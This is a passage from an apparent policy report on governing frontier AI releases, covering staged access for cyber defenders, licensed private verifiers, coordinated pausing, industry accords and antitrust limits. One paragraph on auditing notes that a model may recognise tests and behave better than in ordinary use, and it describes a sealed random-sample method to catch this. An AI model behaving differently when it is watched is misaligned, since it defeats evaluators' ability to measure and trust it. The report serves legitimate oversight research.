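Landolt and colleagues propose restoring defenders' head start by giving them the model first. They point out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on whether to release a model and include little about the order in which people should get it. In their game, a developer first chooses a window of *W* weeks. Defenders get the new model at once, and attackers must use the previous one until the window ends. If *W* is zero, the release is public from the start. Under an embargo, neither side gets the new model during the 48 weeks of the game.

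The two sides then race over each flaw. The defender must find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in) or derive an exploit from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its model. Once the patch ships, about 11% of all systems install it each week, so full protection takes another nine weeks. An attacker with a working exploit does one unit of damage a week, multiplied by the share of systems still unpatched.

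The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding the flaw and then a 26% chance each week of writing the exploit, so the two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for a single flaw, leaving out exploits derived from patches, gives these times.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
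|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the defender wins this race only when it alone has the new model. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's shorter list of steps. By their numbers, though, the attacker has the advantage only with recent models. If both sides used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need about 39.

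The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus 0.05 for each week it withholds the model from attackers. When attackers and defenders compete over two flaws, defenders' welfare is −13.22 if everybody gets Mythos Preview at once. The developer does best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks before attackers, which raises welfare by 3.48, against a delay penalty of 1.2, and makes attacks about a fifth less frequent. Withholding it from attackers for all 48 weeks would raise welfare by only about 0.27 more, less than the additional 1.2 penalty. An embargo carries a penalty of 2.4 and gives defenders no lead.

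These figures rest on estimates of ability that nobody measured directly. Landolt and colleagues took them from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel turned published test results into weekly chances of success. To allow for error, they used the spread of the panel's answers to draw 150 random sets of abilities for each of four past releases. Some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But because one model played all five experts, they may share its mistakes, and the spread of their answers would then understate the uncertainty.

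The length of the window is much less certain than its existence. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. The game can handle at most three flaws, while Mozilla alone fixed 271. The researchers also had no data on how much a developer loses from a week of delay. They set this at 0.05 after a trial version of the game showed that a value near that gives a window between zero and the maximum.

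The assumed developer is also unusually generous because it counts every loss to defenders as its own. If it counted only a tenth of those losses, it would gain about 0.35 from the 24-week window and still lose 1.2, so it would choose a much shorter window or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's choice can fall short of what is best for society. Their game is therefore a good argument for staged access, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide how long each stage lasts.

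### How a rival's release closes the window

The game has only one developer, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work. If a rival releases an equally capable model to the public while the window is still open, attackers can use that model, and the rest of the window protects nobody. The next table repeats the calculation for one flaw with different dates for the rival's release. The defender has Mythos Preview from the start and ships its patch after 10.2 weeks on average.

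| Rival releases after | Attacker has an exploit after | Who finishes first on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 8.4 weeks | Attacker, by 1.8 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 9.6 weeks | Attacker, by 0.6 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 10.4 weeks | Defender, by 0.3 weeks |
| 24 weeks | 11.5 weeks | Defender, by 1.3 weeks |

Even a short period of exclusive access helps the defender, because each week slows the attacker. But the defender needs about eleven weeks without a rival's release to catch up with the attacker. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or 17 weeks, so a 24-week period of exclusive access would probably end early even if every large competitor waited.

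A rival's release also removes the developer's reason to wait. Each further week would lose it sales and give defenders nothing, so it opens access too. A developer that expects a rival to release in week four therefore has no reason to plan a window longer than four weeks, and it may release sooner if being first also wins customers, as in Qi's game. Defenders keep the window if the rival gives them its own model first, but neither company's rules can make the other do that.

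### Rules that their author can rewrite

The main objection to company discretion is that a developer can rewrite its own rule, and will do so when following the rule costs more than changing it. If a month of testing costs $30 million, as in the earlier example, and rewriting the rule would cost only $10 million in lost trust, the developer will rewrite it. The rule therefore fails when caution is expensive, which is when outsiders most need it.

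Developers have given critics some grounds for this worry. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's framework contains a competitor clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on these risks, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". In a lawsuit quoted by IT Pro, California alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

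Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told reporters that the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a welcome sign. But he said that independent, government-approved regulators should also monitor and verify safety, according to KBC.

Developers can reply that good rules have to change because the models do. OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once a year, and BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes. The people closest to a new danger can therefore tighten the rules without waiting for a legislature, though they can also loosen them the same way.

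SB 53 also now makes a developer's published framework legally binding until the developer changes it. However, OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet the law's baseline requirements. It keeps practices that go beyond the law in its separate Preparedness Framework, and these probably remain voluntary.

OpenAI does not claim that company rules are enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company has called for international standards that would define good evidence and set minimum levels for safeguards. One of its reasons is that common standards can solve collective action problems. The race to release is such a problem, and even a developer that knows its own model perfectly is still in it because its rules don't bind its rivals.

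## The case for private verifiers under public licence

A public reviewer can refuse a release but may lack the staff to judge a model. Developers have the staff, but they can rewrite their own rules. Supporters of licensed verifiers would have the government set the outcome that developers must achieve, such as a maximum risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private organisations licensed by the government would then check whether developers achieve it.

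### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government licenses several verifiers in each field, and each developer hires one of them. The verifier regulates the developer directly, using its own tests, monitoring hardware or complaint procedures. The government sets the level of safety that verifiers must achieve and oversees whether they achieve it, so they compete on price and the quality of their tools rather than on how much safety they deliver.

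A private verifier can match AI companies' salaries, so it can hire people who would not accept a civil service salary. It can also change its tests as soon as models change, without waiting for a legislature. If it finds a way to do a thirty-day check in a week, it wins customers, whereas a government office gains little from being quick. If a verifier does poor work, the government can withdraw its licence and developers can move to another.

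*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a fuller version of the proposal, adds that verifiers could adapt their services to countries with different targets without global coordination. It concedes that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, but in 2024 he argued for a market in AI testing companies.

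Verifiers could compete by being lenient, just as developers compete by releasing early. The licence is supposed to prevent this, but a government that can't judge models well may also struggle to judge verifiers.

### How to pay a verifier

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask which payments would make verifiers do their job. They start from the race model by Han and colleagues. In their main example, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The market is worth 100 per unit of time, and taking care costs 1. A good verifier catches a careless developer 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a careful one.

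Their formulas give each developer these earnings:

| Verifier | Developer's choice | Earnings if its rival is careful | Earnings if its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nobody | Careful | 49 | −1 |
| Catches nobody | Careless | 60 | 30 |
| Catches 60% | Careful | 49 | 39 |
| Catches 60% | Careless | 44 | 19 |

If the verifier catches nobody, each developer does better by being careless, although both would earn more if both took care. With these numbers, the verifier must catch at least about 41% of careless developers to make care more profitable for each developer, whatever its rival does.

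Good checking costs a verifier 1 more than a cursory check that catches nobody. Developers can see how well their verifier checks before they decide how careful to be, so they take care only if it checks well. The next table shows what a verifier earns under three ways of paying it 1.2.

| What the government pays for | Good verifier earns | Cursory verifier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer checked | 0.2 | 1.2 |
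| Every careless developer caught | −1 | 0 |
| Every developer checked, unless the verifier missed carelessness | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee rewards cursory verifiers, who get the same money for less work. A bounty for catching careless developers also fails, because a good verifier scares developers into taking care and then has nobody to catch, so it can't recover its costs. A larger bounty would not help, because the good verifier would still not collect it. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts verifiers to exaggerate or invent bad findings.

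In simulations with 50 verifiers and 50 developers, who tend to copy their more successful peers, many verifiers, though not all, became good ones when the government took back their fees for missing something. With bounties, every verifier was cursory and developers stayed careless. But if developers get used to taking care whoever checks them, a cursory verifier has little to miss and also keeps its fee, so verifiers relax and developers can become careless again.

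The result depends on the government finding out what the verifier missed, which Bova and colleagues assume always happens. In that case, the fee only has to exceed the extra cost of good checking, which is 1. If the government discovered only one missed case in ten, a cursory verifier would usually keep its fee, and the fee would have to exceed 10. A government that uses private verifiers therefore needs fewer experts of its own, but it still needs some.

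Bova and colleagues also compare private verifiers with a government that checks developers itself and catches just as many careless ones. The government deters more carelessness, but it also slows developers when speed would be worth the risk. Private verifiers stop investing in those cases because they can't earn their fees. This is an advantage only if excessive caution is a serious problem. The paper finds that excessive caution matters little once the harm to outsiders is large, so the comparison favours private verifiers less for frontier models than for ordinary software.

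### What lawmakers have adopted and proposed

California adopted two laws on verifiers in September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. The agency will designate auditors that meet the criteria, and it must set out how it can suspend or remove those auditors, for example over conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity. Working groups that advise on the criteria must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

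No developer has to use a designated verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. An early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went much further. It would have let private bodies certify models and withdraw the certificate from those that fell short. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

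The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law. From January 2029 these auditors must register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. People conducting an audit can't seek a job with the company until it ends. An earlier draft also banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law does not, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon after the audit still has a reason to judge it leniently.

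Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes audits compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor's report describes whether the developer complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

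A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a vague or lenient framework can pass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026, addresses this with two separate checks. It would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor each year. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

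The Commerce Department would license these verifiers and would have to stop licensing any whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This is close to the payment rule that works in the model by Bova and colleagues, because a verifier loses its income when it misses a weakness. The rule also gives verifiers a reason to write down every doubt, which could make serious warnings hard to find among trivial ones. Congress had not passed any of the federal audit proposals when the lawyer Jonathan Tam reviewed them.

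Without waiting for these laws, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The White House accord of the same month added a voluntary promise of external auditors, and OpenAI reached agreements with its four assessors in November. Embedded evaluators can see more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they work without a public licence.

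| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the verifier | Who admits and can remove it | Who learns the findings | Effect of a bad finding on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The state agency | The audited company; the state receives a yearly report on the verifier's methods | None by law |
| AB 1405 | The client | The state agency, through its register | The audited company | None by law |
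| SB 315 | The developer | The developer, which must hire an independent auditor each year | The act sets rules for publishing results | None directly; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer hires and may pay the compliance auditor | The Commerce Department licenses verifiers that judge safeguards | The Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in, receive reports from licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department can intervene if catastrophe is imminent |
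| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI picks; contracts settle any payment | OpenAI | The public, within limits set by contract | OpenAI decides |

The last entry for the FRONTIER Act is based on a description by the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. The Commerce Department would be a public backstop, able to step in when private checks fail. None of the other arrangements includes a comparable power to stop a release.

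### When the developer is the customer

The main objection to private verifiers is that a verifier chosen and paid by a developer will try to please that developer. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but a developer that dislikes a result can hire another verifier the next year, which has much the same effect. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to verifiers they think will be favourable, though the paper's model leaves this out.

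Suppose a verifier earns equal profits from four developers. If it reports that one developer's model is dangerous, it loses that client and a quarter of its income. If it dishonestly passes the model, it keeps the client, but it would lose its licence and all its income if exposed. Dishonesty is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. With twenty clients, that threshold falls to 5%. A verifier with one client has nothing to gain from honesty, because losing the client is as bad as losing the licence. Frontier AI has few developers, so its verifiers are especially vulnerable to this pressure.

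Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. The banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and before the financial crisis of 2007–8 the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. US regulators had recognised the largest agencies, so a public licence alone did not keep them careful. The conflict of interest was probably only part of the reason for the bad ratings, because Bova and colleagues cite the agencies as an example of overseers who failed to notice new risks.

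### The experiment in Gujarat

Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

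The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of money from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
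- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not from choosing more honest people.

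Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the fixed fees or repeated measurements.

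### What carries over to AI

A common pool of money would be the easiest part to copy. A state could charge every large developer a fee and use the money to pay verifiers, much as New York will charge developers to fund its new office. None of the laws and bills described here funds verifiers this way.

Random assignment is harder because it needs several verifiers who can do the same job. In Gujarat any qualified auditor could measure smoke, but AI evaluators often specialise. METR, for example, measures how well models carry out long tasks, while Goodfire studies their internal workings. A lottery could send the wrong specialist. An advocate of licensed verifiers wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that only "a few independent labs" do such work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois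 delayed its audit requirement to 2028, which gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A guaranteed market may attract new verifiers, but many of the people with the right skills work for the developers.

Measurements of AI models are also harder to repeat than measurements of chimney emissions. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but two teams may test a model in different ways and get different results even if both are careful. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

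deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a way around this. Before a system goes into use, the auditor secretly picks a random sample of its future tasks and publishes an encrypted record of the choice. The system can't tell which tasks count, and the auditor can't change the selection later. Suppose a system fails on 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of test tasks, and halves its failure rate when it recognises one. An ordinary test would find a failure rate of 6%, while a sealed sample would find about 10%. The same sample could show whether an earlier evaluator had been too generous, as the repeated measurements did in Gujarat.

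The proposal is a preprint, and deVadoss tested it only on synthetic data. It measures failures in use, so it can't justify a first release, though a developer could apply it during internal use or a release to a small group of early users. A random sample would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million tasks, even if that failure were catastrophic. A government would have to recheck verifiers' work on such dangers by sending a second expert team to search for what the first one missed.

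That second team would need access to the model, and so far most access depends on the developer's consent. A developer may choose not to renew its agreement with an embedded evaluator that criticises it too harshly, and no other developer has to let that evaluator in. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, had a legal duty to admit an auditor. Illinois's act sets requirements for auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so its auditors depend less on developers' goodwill.

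Truthful reports also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants and focused on the worst polluters, which may be why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. In Illinois, an honest audit report could lead to a fine, but as in California, the fine could cost a developer far less than delaying a release.

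## The case for rules that developers write together

An audit can reveal that a developer was careless, but it doesn't protect a developer from losing customers when it delays a release to be careful. Supporters of joint rules want competitors to solve this problem themselves by committing to the same tests, safeguards and pauses.

In Qi's game, if two developers agreed to wait as long as a developer without rivals would, each would earn about a quarter more than in the race. Society would get about 97% of the improvement that Qi's planner could achieve, even though neither developer was trying to help anyone else. This result relies on Qi's doubtful assumption that extra development always makes a model safer.

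Developers also hold information that outsiders can't easily assemble, such as evidence of distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so they could recognise such a campaign sooner if they shared this information.

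Joint rules can also take effect before a law does. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, but six American companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a procedure for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

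1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in how strongly they bind developers.

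| Version | What triggers a pause | Who tells other developers | Who stops | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A failed test | The developer, if it chooses | Any developer that chooses to, under public pressure | Each developer's own judgement that its safeguards are adequate |
| Formal agreement | A failed test that the members agreed on | The developer, as the agreement requires | Every member with a similar model | Meeting the agreed thresholds |
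| Shared auditor | A failed test run by the auditor | The auditor | Every client with a similar model, under its contract with the auditor | The auditor's finding that the thresholds are met |
| Law | A failed test that the law requires | The developer or a regulator | Every developer the law covers | Meeting the legal thresholds |

Under this procedure, developers don't have to pause unless a test finds a danger. In 2023, by contrast, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to stop its largest training runs for six months, whatever its tests had found. Tens of thousands of people signed, but, as Felstead notes, no developer paused.

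Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer whose model fails a test has little reason to tell anyone, because it may be the only one to stop. A formal agreement removes the fear of stopping alone, but a developer can still avoid a pause by testing badly. A shared auditor prevents this by running the tests itself. A developer that is behind could still pressure the auditor, because it would gain if a failed test stopped the leader for a few months.

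### When a joint pause holds

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to pause after one of them finds a dangerous capability. Each can keep the agreement or secretly continue. The table gives invented earnings in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 40, 40 | 15, 50 |
| A continues | 50, 15 | 30, 30 |

Developers A and B would both rather pause together than continue together. But A earns $10 million more by continuing than by pausing if B pauses, and $15 million more if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue even if they promised to pause.

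Now suppose that each developer has put down a $20 million deposit, which it loses if it breaks the pause, and that breaches are always detected.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 40, 40 | 15, 30 |
| A continues | 30, 15 | 10, 10 |

Each developer now does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so the joint pause is stable. If only 60% of breaches were discovered, the expected penalty would be $12 million, and each developer would do whatever it expected the other to do. If fewer than 50% were discovered, the pause would fail even between developers that trusted each other.

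Developers can see at once when a rival releases a model early, but they can't see a rival's training runs. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In Qi's game, a binding conditional promise like this would end the race. But Anthropic's statement is not binding, and nobody has yet built a way to check whether other developers have slowed down or paused.

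Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers use perplexity as a common measure, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A numerical limit is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But perplexity can miss dangerous skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, so the other measurements would matter a great deal. Inspectors would also need to know that a company had not left a model out of its reports.

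Even a perfectly enforced pause binds only the developers that join. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Just Security. If American companies paused for longer than that, outsiders could reach the same dangerous capability before the pause ended. A pause of a few weeks to fix a specific fault carries much less of this risk. For longer pauses, Anthropic says that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

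### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he argued that safety research could not keep up as AI sped up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that existing safeguards were too weak. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries.

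Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, which a company can do with little risk of losing its market. Coordination on pace is different because a developer that slows down alone gets the $15 million outcome in the table.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei the same day. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, saying each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's refusal matters most for a joint pause, because Meta builds frontier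 models and could win customers from the companies that slowed down.

Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets out four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates for these layers, and CNA lists those dates.

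| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
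| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and none of its four layers governs pace, so a company could meet every deadline and still release its next model as early as it liked. The accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. After the December meeting, the companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls would monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

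The accord could still make a later pause easier to enforce. An auditor who already checks a company's training controls could probably also check whether the company had stopped a training run. A company that broke its promise would also face some legal risk, even without a penalty in the accord, since California is suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading statements about safety.

### The planned Standards Authority

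In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation run by its industry's members that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government oversight. Independent technical experts would hold most seats on the AI body's board, and developers would provide most of its money, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, whichever country it came from, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

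OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on such a body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which uses the body's tentative name, Stan (2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

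An online claim that the Authority opened in October seems to be wrong. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, the accord's signatories agreed at the December meeting to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. They would have had less need to do so if the Authority had already been running. xAI had stayed out of the Forum until at least the summer, so even that group did not include every large American developer.

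The Authority's planned work includes standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The founders have also considered letting it test models itself. They approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run the Authority. News reports of the plan describe no voting rule or enforcement powers.

The voting rule could greatly change the standards. Suppose the three founders would accept at most 10, 30 and 60 days of testing before a release. If every member could veto a longer period, the standard would be 10 days. A majority vote would produce 30. A board with an independent majority, as Hassabis proposed, could choose 60, but the member that would accept only 10 might then leave.

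An American broker generally can't deal with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, but an AI developer could leave the Authority and go on selling its models. Without a law requiring membership, the Authority would need some other penalty, such as the loss of a deposit or of customers who refuse to buy from non-members.

### Why members choose weak enforcement

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), the economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty ask how strictly a body run by its members will enforce its rules. They model brokers who can cheat their clients and a joint body that investigates some deals. Their argument runs as follows:

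1. A client can't see whether a broker cheated, so the broker stays honest only if it has enough to lose when an investigator catches it.
2. What it can lose is its fee. If investigations are rare, the fee must be high to keep the broker honest.
3. Competition can't push the fee below that level, because clients know that a cheaper broker would cheat them.
4. Brokers therefore earn more when their own body investigates less, even though they compete on price.

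A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A broker can steal $100 from a deal, but loses both that money and its fee if an investigator checks the deal. Each investigation costs $400, which clients pay through a charge on every deal. A client would pay up to $480 in total for an honest broker.

| Share of deals investigated | Lowest fee that keeps brokers honest | Cost of investigations per deal | Client pays in total |
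|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400 | $80 | $480 |
| 40% | $150 | $160 | $310 |
| 50% | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 80% | $25 | $320 | $345 |

Clients would choose to investigate half of all deals, because that costs them least. The brokers choose 20%, which gives them the highest fee that clients will still pay.

If officials could add investigations of their own at $625 each, they would keep adding them until the total reached 40%, since beyond that point another investigation would cost clients more than it saved them in fees. Brokers would then gain nothing from having their own body investigate fewer deals, so it might as well investigate 40% itself at the lower cost. In the paper, a credible threat works by leading the members' body to enforce just enough to keep the government from stepping in. But if an investigation cost officials $2,500, they would stop at 20%, and the threat would have no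 effect.

The American government's threat to step in looks weak for AI, because officials with so few resources would find it hard to replace even poor enforcement by an industry body. The government's testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI by the administration), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

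The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the government could act, but without published criteria, developers can't tell how much enforcement would prevent another suspension. State laws may be a more useful threat, because developers can see what legislators require and what they are likely to require next.

The model also differs from AI because weak enforcement harms the brokers' own clients, whom the brokers have to keep willing to buy. If a frontier AI system harms strangers, the developer and its customers may not care enough to demand stricter rules. However, AI developers lose money by racing each other, so, unlike the brokers, they have a reason to enforce a later release date. A joint body is therefore more likely to enforce rules that stop members from undercutting each other than rules that protect outsiders at members' expense.

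### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making agreements that harm their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including those to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of the reasons for them. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

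Felstead finds that the legal risk of coordinated pausing depends on how it is arranged. Purely voluntary pauses raise little concern because each developer decides alone. A formal agreement carries the highest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's product. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the risk. Without such a law, the notices, checks and penalties that make a pause stable would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

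A safety motive may not protect cooperating developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause in AI more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the market. But a developer that misjudged how a court would rule could owe three times the damage it caused.

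Competitors can also use technical cooperation to avoid having to improve. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls the 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement on AI safeguards could similarly keep developers from going beyond a minimum standard.

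Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei, which seems weak proof of a binding agreement. The suit still shows that companies have to consider private plaintiffs as well as the government. Amodei's essay had acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them.

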